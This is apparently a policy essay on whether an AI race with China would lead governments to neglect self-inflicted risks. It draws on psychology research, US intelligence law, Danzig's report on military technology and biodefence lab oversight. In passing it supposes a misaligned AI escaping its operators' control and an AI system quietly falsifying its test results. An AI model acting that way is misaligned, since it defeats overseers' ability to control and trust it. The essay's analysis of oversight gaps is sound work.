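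In the technical sense used here, people feel "challenged" when they think their resources match the task, and threatened when they do not. A country with a comfortable lead might therefore approach an AI race as a challenge and process information fairly well. Staw and his co-authors would expect more pressure for uniformity in that case, because the group believes it can win. Many American officials believe they are in this position, and the two theories make different predictions about it.

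Other experiments found that threat improved the way groups worked. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported in 1991 that both leaders and members became more receptive to other people's information under stress, according to an abstract from the Simons Center (2012), an American centre that studies cooperation between government agencies. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* (Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu, 2023) describes an experiment with 105 people in which expecting a threat helped small groups keep cooperating. Better cooperation may help a team follow safety procedures, but it may also help the team hide a fault.

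Evidence about whole organisations is harder to interpret. *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* followed a newspaper company's response to digital publishing over several years. Such companies typically ignore a new opportunity until they see it as a threat, and then they act but become more rigid. Framing loss of control as a threat could likewise attract funding for the problem but lead to an unimaginative response. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of research and concluded that scholars have applied the thesis loosely and still need to clarify which threats make organisations rigid. A rival's slow technical progress may not have that effect.

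### Intended and unintended harm

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether intent changes how large a harm seems. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that readers who believed he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39% higher than those who believed it was a mistake, although the employees lost the same amount.

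In another experiment, participants read about a town that had run short of water, saw the resulting costs listed in quick succession, and estimated the total. The true figure was $2,862. People who thought the shortage was unintended estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted a river estimated $5,120. The difference remained when the researchers offered money for accurate answers.

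Accounts of this experiment disagree about the comparison group. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion of the river, whereas the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* and a blog post, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe a drought. If it was a drought, the dollar figures compare a deliberate act with a natural event. A misaligned AI system is closer to the executive's honest mistake in the pay-cut study, because people built it and could have built it more carefully. That study is therefore the better guide, though its effect was smaller.

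As the blog post points out, people estimated the unintended damage about correctly but exaggerated the intended damage. If officials reason similarly, they will judge the risk of losing control about correctly but overestimate the harm a rival could do. When the diversion was deliberate, estimates rose to about 1.8 times the true figure, which would be just enough to reverse the choice between the fast and careful programmes in the invented example. The comparison is only suggestive, because participants were adding up damage that had already happened, while officials have to estimate future risks.

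Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020), Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues asked 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training to rate the severity of harms from 1 to 9. The deliberate and accidental harms covered the same range, but all three groups rated the deliberate ones as more severe. The legal professionals rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group did, and deliberate harms about the same. Baez and colleagues regard the professionals as less biased about accidents. The finding is less reassuring for self-inflicted risk, because the professionals saw a wider gap between deliberate and accidental harm.

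People also judge harm more leniently when it is a by-product of something else. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* repeated an earlier study in two samples, 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. Both groups rated an action as more moral if it caused harm as a side effect than if it caused the harm directly, by just under half a standard deviation. An escaped AI system would be a side effect of a programme meant to protect the country.

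Ames and Fiske suggest that governments may spend too much on preventing terrorism and too little on problems such as global warming and malnutrition. But there is a reasonable argument that intent matters. A hostile government can adapt to defences and attack again, so it may be more dangerous in future than an unintentional threat that does the same damage now. This is a weaker reason to put hostile governments ahead of AI than ahead of floods, because a capable misaligned system might also adapt to the people trying to stop it.

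### Harm from a protector

Research on betrayal gives the opposite prediction. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported that people reacted more strongly to harm from someone or something meant to protect them than to the same harm from another source. For example, participants wanted harsher punishment for a guard who stole than for an ordinary thief.

The aversion also affected choices about safety. In one problem, drivers in a serious crash have a 2% chance of dying with the first air bag. The second reduces this to 1% but adds a 0.01% chance that the bag itself will kill the driver. The total risk with the second air bag is 1.01%, about half that of the first, yet many people preferred the first, accepting a higher risk of death to avoid a small chance of being killed by the air bag itself.

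By this logic, citizens should be especially angry about an AI system that their own government built to defend them and then lost control of. A government that expected such anger would have a strong political reason to test its systems. But Koehler and Gershoff studied people who rely on protection, not those who provide it, and the officials in charge of a crash programme might respond to the prospect of public anger by concealing faults. The public also can't resent a hazard it doesn't know about, and it would have difficulty learning of one in a secret programme.

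### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually their current situation, and feel losses more sharply than equal gains. They also tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses.

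In their 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky reported that 80% of 95 people chose a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200 pounds (0.8 × 4,000), but it offered a 20% chance of losing nothing.

An official who regards a slower programme as certain defeat is in the same position as people who gamble to avoid a sure loss. The fast programme offers a chance of keeping the country's lead, and the official may take it despite knowing that the system could escape control. Prospect theory therefore predicts that officials are more likely to discount this risk than to overlook it.

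The experimental evidence for prospect theory is strong. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the theory's original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the pattern of choices for 94% of the items, though the effects were often smaller.

Applying the theory to foreign policy is more difficult. In a 1998 book, the political scientist Rose McDermott used it to explain why President Jimmy Carter approved a military rescue of the American hostages in Tehran. By April 1980 negotiations had failed and Carter's popularity had fallen, and a risky mission offered a way to recover those losses. The commanders called the mission off after several helicopters broke down. One of the remaining helicopters then struck a transport aircraft, and eight servicemen died without any Iranian attack. A military inquiry later criticised the secrecy of the planning, which had prevented an independent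 review and a full rehearsal.

The deaths were a self-inflicted harm from an emergency operation, but they can be explained without prospect theory. A president who weighed the options coolly could also have approved the mission once diplomacy had stalled. Jack Levy, another political scientist, points out that researchers seldom know which reference point a leader was using. If they infer from a risky decision that the leader was facing a loss, the explanation becomes circular.

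Prospect theory can even predict caution about AI. Kahneman and Tversky found that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which is one reason they buy insurance. An official who thought there was a 1% chance of losing control of AI might therefore act as if the chance were higher. The reference point matters too, since an official who takes the present American lead for granted may prefer to avoid risks to protect it.

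Prospect theory also fits awkwardly with threat rigidity, which predicts that organisations under threat will stick with what they know. George et al. (2006) combined the two theories to explain how managers respond to threats and opportunities. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* had already separately tested the aspects of a threat that matter in each theory, and found that threats had the predicted effects but opportunities did not. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* is a meta-analysis of 113 studies of how organisations respond to disappointing performance. Many of the studies had conflicting results, which the paper attributes to differences in conditions and in the actions studied. A government crash programme could count as a gamble or as a familiar habit, so its existence would not show which theory was right.

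### Overconfidence and the illusion of control

People may think they have more influence over events than they do, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called the illusion of control. In 1975 she described a lottery in which 53 office workers bought one-dollar tickets. Some chose their ticket and others received one. When a colleague later asked to buy the tickets, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In an AI programme, the illusion would lead officials to trust a system because they had picked its developers and approved its safeguards.

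The finding that choosing makes people feel more likely to succeed, even when it doesn't improve their chances, has not held up well. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in which choosing rarely had this effect. In the exceptions, participants seem to have believed beforehand that some options were better than others. General overconfidence is better established, particularly people's tendency to give estimates with too narrow a margin of error.

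Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon discussed several of these biases in a 2007 essay on war and peace. They argued that every bias on their list favours hawks, meaning people who prefer confrontation to compromise. Leaders overrate their own strength and control, read hostility into a rival's behaviour, dislike a proposal because the rival made it, and take risks to avoid a loss. Kahneman and Renshon concluded that hawks are more persuasive than their arguments deserve, not that hawks are usually wrong.

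Kahneman and Renshon's list leaves out biases that would favour restraint. People often judge harm from an action more severely than harm from failing to act, and many prefer to leave things as they are. Either tendency could make an official reluctant to start a dangerous programme. Kahneman and Renshon also wrote mainly about decisions on war. Overconfidence in one's own system applies readily to the case of a misaligned AI, but the tendency to read hostility into a rival affects self-inflicted risk only indirectly, by making speed seem more necessary.

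### Strong emotion and neglected probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2003 article on terrorism that people who feel strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. He called this "probability neglect". In a small experiment, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer. A tenfold difference in the risk changed their answers less when he had described the disease in gruesome detail.

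He also relied on experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, in which an emotional penalty, a painful electric shock, made participants nearly indifferent to the odds. They would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a much larger project, retested another experiment from the 2001 article, in which people chose between money and a kiss from a film star. It did not reproduce the effect. The project did not test the result for electric shocks, but the failed replication is a reason for caution about the general claim.

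Even if Sunstein is right, probability neglect leads people to focus on whichever danger is easier to picture. After a speech about enemy missiles, that would be the danger from the rival. But films about machines that escape their makers have been popular for decades, and an official thinking of one might exaggerate self-inflicted risk. This kind of fear would not draw attention to less dramatic failures, such as a system that quietly falsifies its test results.

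### Pressure for agreement

The psychologist Irving Janis gave "groupthink" its modern meaning, the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives. He developed the idea in 1972 from American decisions such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Members keep doubts to themselves and take silence for consent, and some of them shield the leader from bad news. Janis listed seven signs of a defective decision, including failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice, which in a crash programme would include self-inflicted risk.

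The experimental evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is weak. An early laboratory test, *Groupthink*, gave it mixed support. Very cohesive groups without sound procedures tended to make the worst decisions, as Janis would expect, and they disagreed little. But moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions, and the support for Janis emerged only after the researchers redefined their categories of cohesion. Other researchers did produce poor decisions by combining cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. In one of their experiments, groups that had an excuse ready for doing badly made better decisions, so the poor decisions may have come from members protecting their reputations.

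Studies of real governments also give the theory little support. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters assess historical accounts of the cases Janis had used. Poor procedures predicted groupthink, but neither cohesiveness nor an external threat did so reliably. This is a problem for the neglect claim, since it suggests that a badly organised cabinet will overlook risks in calm times too. Staw and his co-authors, by contrast, had earlier observed that every failure in Janis's book involved an external threat, and thought this might be the real starting point. Cases chosen for their bad outcomes cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how many threatened groups decided well.

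### Posner and Vermeule's defence of fear

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, reject the idea that governments panic in emergencies. Their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance* is about terrorism and civil liberties, and it makes an argument that applies more widely:

1. Fear is useful. It directs attention to a danger and gives people the energy to deal with it, while people who feel no fear are often complacent.
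2. Officials are not a frightened crowd. They have experience, advisers and time to consult them, even when the public is alarmed.
3. Bad decisions in past emergencies do not prove panic, since governments also make bad decisions in quiet times and sensible ones in emergencies.
4. Rules meant to restrain frightened officials have costs, and the judges or legislators who apply them may be frightened too.

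PsyPost's *fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* reports that Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined results from 248 independent samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages were effective, especially when they told people how to avoid the danger and asked them to act only once. The studies were not about national security, but they suggest that a warning about loss of control could also work if it came with a specific remedy.

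The wartime internment of Japanese Americans shows how hard the third step is to judge. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order more than ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which is longer than a panic would normally last. Yet a congressional commission concluded in 1983 that the causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Hysteria that lasts for months may be more relevant to an AI race than a panic that lasts a few days.

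Posner and Vermeule argue well against the view that frightened officials are simply irrational, but they offer less on the risks those officials don't fear. Whether fear reduces self-inflicted risk depends on what officials are afraid of. A government that is afraid of China may study China closely and competently while paying no more attention to its own laboratories than before.

### From the laboratory to a race lasting years

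Experiments on students would be of little use if experienced officials thought differently. In experiments that Lior Sheffer and colleagues published in 2018, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to several common errors as members of the public. Their attitude to risk changed with the wording of a choice, and they were more inclined than the public to continue with a failing policy because of what it had already cost. That inclination would be dangerous in a crash programme that had spent billions of dollars before its tests revealed a fault.

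The difference in duration is a bigger obstacle to applying these findings to a technological race. The threat of a shock lasts for minutes, whereas a race can go on for years, with elections, staff changes and time for second opinions. Keinan's finding of narrowed search and Mather's findings about stress are therefore weak evidence about a multi-year AI strategy. They may still apply on particular days, such as when a rival announces a new model and an official has to decide overnight whether to skip a test. Loss framing and the greater weight people give to intended harm do not require acute stress, so they could influence decisions throughout a race.

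Unlike individuals, agencies have records, specialists and required reviews, which can catch one person's mistake. But an agency can also keep a correct estimate from reaching its leaders. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they thought such a failure was. Engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, while some managers estimated 1 in 100,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule but faced no threat to national survival, so an agency can badly underestimate the dangers of its own technology even when no one has framed the situation as an emergency.

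### Survey experiments on a race with China

The most direct test would be to compare support for safety rules between people shown a message about an AI race with China and people shown no such message. No published survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison.

The closest evidence is an experiment on Americans that GovAI, a research organisation concerned with the governance of AI, ran in 2018 as part of a wider survey. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the survey's sample as 2,000, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two articles warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a control group read no article. Everyone then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI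 and with cooperating with China.

The message about staying ahead barely changed opinion. One of the two warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Most people did not see the policies as alternatives, and the correlation between their two answers was only −0.05.

This is mild evidence against the idea that a race message makes people careless, but the experiment has weaknesses as a test of that idea. Every respondent, including those in the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so no group answered without seeing a race message. Neither question was about domestic safety rules, although the one on cooperation mentioned common safety standards as an example. The warnings were also about war, which requires an attacker.

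Polls from 2026 show that Americans care about safety even when a question mentions China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters had to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Rachyl Jones's Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll that found more support for AI guardrails than for the view that American technological leadership over China is important. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for such guardrails paid for that poll.

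Survey answers depend on what the question asks people to weigh against safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, respondents rated the importance of American dominance in AI from 0 to 10 without giving anything up for it, and most rated it highly. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

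*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stronger method, a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare policies whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, people on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). No respondents read a message about an AI race, so the experiment provides a baseline for public opinion but doesn't show how such a message would affect it.

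In a better experiment, researchers would independently vary two messages, one about a rival's progress and one about loss of control, and ask participants about specific measures such as compulsory tests or a rule for stopping. They could also ask participants to list the dangers of a crash programme without prompting, which would show whether the race message made them forget self-inflicted risk or only care less about it. Since voters don't decide when to switch off a model, the most useful participants would be officials and legislative staff.

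## Why threat assessments look outward

A government could neglect self-inflicted risk even if none of its officials were frightened, hurried or biased. Officials mostly answer the questions their superiors ask, and the people who study foreign threats usually work in different offices and under different laws from those who check domestic safety.

### From the question to the decision

Suppose a government wants to know whether to speed up its AI programme. The assessment might go through these stages:

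1. Someone commissions it. The president or a legislative committee asks the intelligence agencies how close the rival is to superhuman AI, but does not ask how reliable the government's own systems are.
2. A mandate sets its limits. The agencies study foreign governments, so they report on the rival's chips, laboratories and intentions.
3. Analysts collect the data. They have satellite pictures and intercepted messages about the rival. The best evidence about domestic systems is in the test records of the companies that build them, which may treat those records as trade secrets.
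4. Colleagues review the draft. They need security clearances, and many are specialists on the rival country. They can catch a mistake about Chinese chip production, but they have no reason to look for a chapter on American training methods.
5. Someone acts on the result. The defence ministry reads that the rival is close and asks for a faster programme. A warning about the government's own systems would go to the programme's managers, who would have to delay their work if they accepted it.

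The officials have all done their jobs properly, yet the government has assessed only the external threat and not the self-inflicted risk. Training them to resist bias would not help, because assessing self-inflicted risk was never part of their job.

If this division of labour is the main cause, the same gap should appear even when nobody describes the rival as a mortal threat. An emergency framing could still widen the gap. A frightened government orders more studies of the rival and listens more closely to the office that writes them, while the safety office, if there is one, carries on as before.

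The third stage is a particular problem for AI. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Toner observed that many people were worried about deliberate misuse of AI, and argued that accidents were just as urgent. The accidents they described included misalignment, loss of control, and failures on unfamiliar inputs. Their first recommendation was that governments help companies share information about accidents and near misses. Without this information, an office assessing domestic AI would have to rely on what developers chose to disclose.

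### What the law asks of American intelligence

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), "foreign intelligence" means information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or about international terrorism. "Counterintelligence" means protection against spying, sabotage and assassination carried out on behalf of foreigners or terrorists. Neither definition covers a faulty American AI system.

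The law also has a broader category, "national intelligence", which Congress rewrote in December 2004. It includes information from inside or outside the United States about threats to the country, its people, property or interests, and about "any other matter bearing on" national or homeland security. The information must concern more than one government agency. An American system that might escape its operators' control would seem to qualify, so the law allows intelligence agencies to assess it but does not instruct them to.

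The best-known instruction comes after the section of the U.S. Code titled *National intelligence strategy*. Since 2021, it has required the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to send Congress a yearly assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". The assessment must be unclassified, though it may have a secret annex. It goes to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses. The law doesn't list the committees that deal with commerce and science, which would be more likely to write safety rules for AI companies.

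The Senate and House intelligence committees held their 2026 hearings on the assessment on 18 and 19 March, according to ODNI's *Congressional Testimonies 2026* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *2026 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026) lists the House witnesses as the director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The FBI investigates crimes inside the United States, but none of the five agencies exists to test or license technology.

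U.S. intelligence agencies do assess accidents that might happen abroad. The U.S. Code requires a report every two years on their work on biological threats from certain foreign countries. FindLaw's *Biennial reports on foreign biological threats* defines these threats to include natural epidemics and accidental exposures as well as attacks. An older provision, in OpenJurist's *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence*, called for a yearly report on the safety and security of Russia's nuclear facilities and forces. Congress has therefore accepted accidents as a proper subject for intelligence when the dangerous facilities belong to another country.

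There are good reasons to limit intelligence agencies to foreign threats. The 1947 act that created the CIA denied it police powers and any role in internal security, and Senate investigators found in the 1970s that several agencies had nevertheless spied on American citizens. An intelligence agency with the power to inspect AI companies could learn a great deal about their customers. Specialists on the Chinese leadership are also poorly qualified to judge whether a model is misaligned. Even net assessment, the Pentagon's practice of comparing American and rival strengths, mainly concerns how the two sides would fare against each other.

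Some offices, such as aviation and drug regulators, look inward. Outward-looking threat assessments therefore lead to neglect only where no such office exists or where its findings never reach the officials who decide. Dangers that depend on both sides can still go unassessed because each office studies only one side. In a paper on inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, RAND found no sign that the American government had a method it consistently used to assess that risk. An intelligence agency can study Russian warning systems and a safety engineer can study American ones, but whether a false alarm leads to war depends on how the two countries react to each other.

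### Secrecy and conflicting mandates

In a secret programme, people are allowed to see only the information they need for their own work. This makes espionage harder, but it also excludes most of the people who might notice a fault, including academics, competitors and journalists. The remaining reviewers often depend on the programme for their contracts or careers.

Insiders can still find serious faults when their work is secret. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Secrecy kept his paper from the public until 2013, so for more than four decades voters could not use his conclusion to press for safer weapons.

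A different problem arises when one body both promotes a programme and judges its safety. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely for this reason. Even an honest agency head who must deliver a system by a certain date will notice every week of delay, whereas an accident that a longer test would have prevented may never happen, or may happen under a successor.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes excessive confidence in new weapons partly to competition between the armed services and partly to programme managers who misrepresent a weapon's prospects to win resources. The article is about whether weapons will work as promised, not whether they are safe. But a manager who exaggerates a system's reliability to win funding will find it awkward to report later that the system behaves unpredictably.

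The people who promote a technology are often the ones who understand it best. An independent reviewer who lacks their knowledge may approve a bad design or reject a good one. This is a serious problem with AI, because most of the relevant experts work for the developers.

### Danzig's argument about superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Bill Clinton, warned the American military about its own technology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. When CNAS launched the report, it said he considered military superiority an appropriate priority. He denied only that superiority is the same thing as security.

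The usual case for superiority is that it deters enemies. Danzig replied that deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Fear of retaliation may keep a foreign leader from attacking, but it does not prevent a software error or keep a technician from misreading an instruction.

He also argued that success in the race makes accidents more likely. New military technologies are complex and hard to understand, and they interact in ways nobody has tested. Rivals soon copy them, so more systems are in use and interacting. Many of the new owners will also have lower safety standards and less money for safety than the United States. He concluded that progress towards superiority "should be expected to increase rather than reduce" the risk of losing control. He counted sabotage as "loss of control", along with accidents and unforeseen effects, so only part of what he describes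 is self-inflicted risk.

Danzig also had little faith in the promise that a person would always make the final decision. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) illustrates the problem with two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot missile battery's computer identified a British jet as hostile, the operators did not override it in time, and both airmen died. The Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and an American pilot died. Operators who get all their information from a machine cannot check it independently.

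Danzig argued that before the armed forces come to depend on a system, engineers should build in ways to limit the damage from a failure. Red teams, groups whose job is to find weaknesses, should give an outside view, and commanders should put some of the effort they spend preparing for attacks into preparing for accidents. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and joint contingency plans, since an escaped pathogen or AI system could cross borders.

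The argument is weak on measurement. Danzig said that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so he could predict that they would rise but not by how much. A general could reasonably answer that a large, visible military advantage is worth an accident risk of unknown size. The prediction can also be wrong. The US Air Force's rate of serious accidents per flying hour fell by more than 90% between the early 1950s and the 1990s, while its aircraft became far more complex. But the Air Force learned from thousands of crashes, each of which killed few people compared with the worst accidents Danzig had in mind. A programme that might not survive its first serious failure could not learn that way.

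Danzig's report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, used before starting a new programme. As Breaking Defense gives the questions, they ask:

- how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon
- whether the United States would regret the work if the technology leaked or if others stole or copied it
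- how foreign intelligence might misread the programme
- whether defences could come first, or at least at the same time
- how to make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce
- which red-team exercises would help to answer the other questions

These are sensible questions, and few programmes had to answer any like them. But almost all concern what others might do with the technology or think about it, and none directly addresses what would happen if the technology failed in American hands. Even officials who were unusually worried about their own research described the danger mostly in terms of other people's behaviour.

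In August 2017, Open Philanthropy made a grant to pay for Danzig's warning, a report that no government office had commissioned. It later gave another $400,352 so that he could take the report's ideas to officials. The foundation was already concerned about global catastrophes, so its support is weak evidence that he was right.

Danzig has since put more emphasis on speed. In July 2025 he discussed a new paper on AI and cybersecurity in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI can find and repair weaknesses in software, and he argued that whoever does this first gains a large but temporary advantage. He said the Defense Department knew about AI and now needed "to get out of bed". He was sceptical of AGI and superintelligence as concepts, and expected AI to advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others.

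His two positions are compatible if faster adoption mainly means repairing vulnerable software, which would prevent some accidents as well as attacks, but they conflict if it means putting more complex and poorly understood systems into military use, because in 2018 he blamed accidents on those conditions.

In the same interview, Danzig explained institutional neglect without relying on individual bias. He said that bureaucracies, like AI models, have built-in weights. The Army concentrates on land, the Navy on the sea and the Air Force on the air. No service exists for cyber operations, so they get too little weight when officials divide budgets and decide promotions. Danzig did not apply this argument to safety, but it extends easily. If no service or senior officer has accident prevention as a main task, no one involved in budget and promotion decisions loses anything when it is left out.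 He thought that change would have to come from civilian leaders working with open-minded officers, and that Congress could speed it up or slow it down but not direct it.

### American biodefence after 2001

Danzig also told ChinaTalk that as under secretary of the navy in the 1990s, he had pushed the military to take biological warfare more seriously and vaccinate some troops against anthrax. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Foreign terrorists were obvious suspects because some of the letters carried the date of the September attacks and the words "Death to America". By November, however, the FBI was publicly describing a probable lone offender inside the United States.

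The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI closed the case in 2010. In February 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in a flask that Ivins controlled, but the committee thought the FBI had overstated the strength of that link, and it gave no opinion on his guilt.

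If the FBI was right, the letters were misuse by an insider and not self-inflicted risk, but they still showed that a defensive laboratory could be the source of the danger it was supposed to counter.

The government responded by building many more such laboratories. Yearly spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion within three years. In October 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment, which handle germs such as Ebola, had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. The GAO later found that, at the next level down, the number of laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous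 germs rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010.

The GAO also surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none had the job of tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories, so none was responsible for determining the risks of having so many. Each agency and university could judge its own building safe without anyone estimating the combined chance of an accident across all the laboratories.

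Unlike the combined risk from the laboratories, the terrorist threat had an office responsible for assessing it, a deadline and a method that outsiders could criticise. In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a study of 28 agents that terrorists might use. In 2008 another National Research Council committee advised the department not to use the study in its existing form.

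In one laboratory accident, in February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber. The law required the university to report the infection, but it did not. The infection became public in 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked for the university's records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, then suspended the university's work on the most dangerous germs.

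### The Boston laboratory

In 2003 NIH agreed to pay $128 million towards a high-containment laboratory at Boston University, in a crowded part of the city. NIH also had to assess the risk to the neighbours, so the agency that wanted the laboratory was judging whether it was safe.

Local people had particular reasons for concern. In 2004 three of the university's researchers caught tularaemia, another bacterial disease, from a dangerous strain they had believed was harmless. The public did not find out until January 2005, while the new laboratory was still awaiting approval. Residents went to court, and in 2006 a Massachusetts judge rejected the state's environmental approval. In its review, the state had treated a release of anthrax as the worst case. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the state had not considered what would happen if a contagious germ escaped.

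NIH published a further assessment in 2007 and concluded that the city site was no more dangerous than less crowded ones. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to check it. That November, the council's committee found that the assessment was not "sound and credible", had not properly developed worst-case scenarios, and lacked the information needed to compare the sites. The committee also wanted NIH to consider germs that spread easily between people. It did not conclude that the laboratory was unsafe, and it accepted that cities could host such laboratories.

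The review led NIH to appoint outside advisers and produce a much longer assessment in 2012, covering 13 pathogens. NIH again judged the risk to the public to be very low. Nobody had good grounds for that conclusion in 2007, because the easily transmitted germs were the ones most likely to overturn it. Work at the highest containment level began only in 2018, and supporters of biodefence could fairly complain that a valuable laboratory had stood partly unused for years with little change in the conclusion.

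### Did the emergency cause the gap?

A 2009 GAO report gives some support to this explanation. The GAO described the early expansion as a response to an emergency, in which each agency used money from Congress to build what it thought it needed, and called the initial lack of a national strategy understandable. But more than seven years after the attacks, the auditors still found no project based on a government-wide assessment of what the country needed. The emergency explains the haste of 2002 much better than the lack of an assessment in 2009.

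Oversight was also weak before the attacks. From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they sent or received certain dangerous germs, but not if they only kept them. Nobody had a complete count of the laboratories then either.

The emergency improved oversight in some respects. In June 2002 Congress required everyone who possessed the listed germs to register, and people who handled them to undergo background checks. The rules that followed also required laboratories to report infections and releases, which is why Texas A&M's failure to report was illegal. The background checks guarded against people with bad intentions, which fits what Corry calls threat logic, but the reporting rules also covered accidents. A government that feared bioterrorism could therefore regulate its own laboratories more strictly, but it regulated each one separately and made nobody responsible for the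 total risk.

A similar failure in Britain suggests that conflicting mandates can cause neglect even without a comparable emergency. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock disease, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains. The environment and farming ministry licensed and inspected work at the site and also paid for research there. An official review recommended giving the regulation of such laboratories to the national health and safety agency.

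The American emergency therefore did more to increase the hazard than to create the gap in oversight. It rapidly multiplied the laboratories in an existing system where nobody was responsible for their combined risk. This is a weaker version of the neglect claim, but still a serious one for AI, where a crash programme would also grow faster than the offices that check it.

Congress later made outside review a condition of funding for at least one project, a new animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Before releasing construction money, it required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risks and the National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2010 the council's committee used the department's own figures to calculate a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and cause an infection during the laboratory's 50-year life. The department changed the design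 and in 2012 lowered the estimate to 0.11%, which a second committee considered too optimistic. The department still had a conflict of interest, but Congress had required it to show its calculations to reviewers who did not share that conflict.

Other changes came more slowly. A 2010 order by President Barack Obama led to stricter rules for the most dangerous germs. Even so, in 2015 the Defense Department found that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. In 2017 the GAO reported that the programme overseeing dangerous germs was still not fully independent, because it was part of the CDC and the agriculture department, which run laboratories of their own. The programme had reduced this conflict of interest by having one department inspect the other's laboratories.

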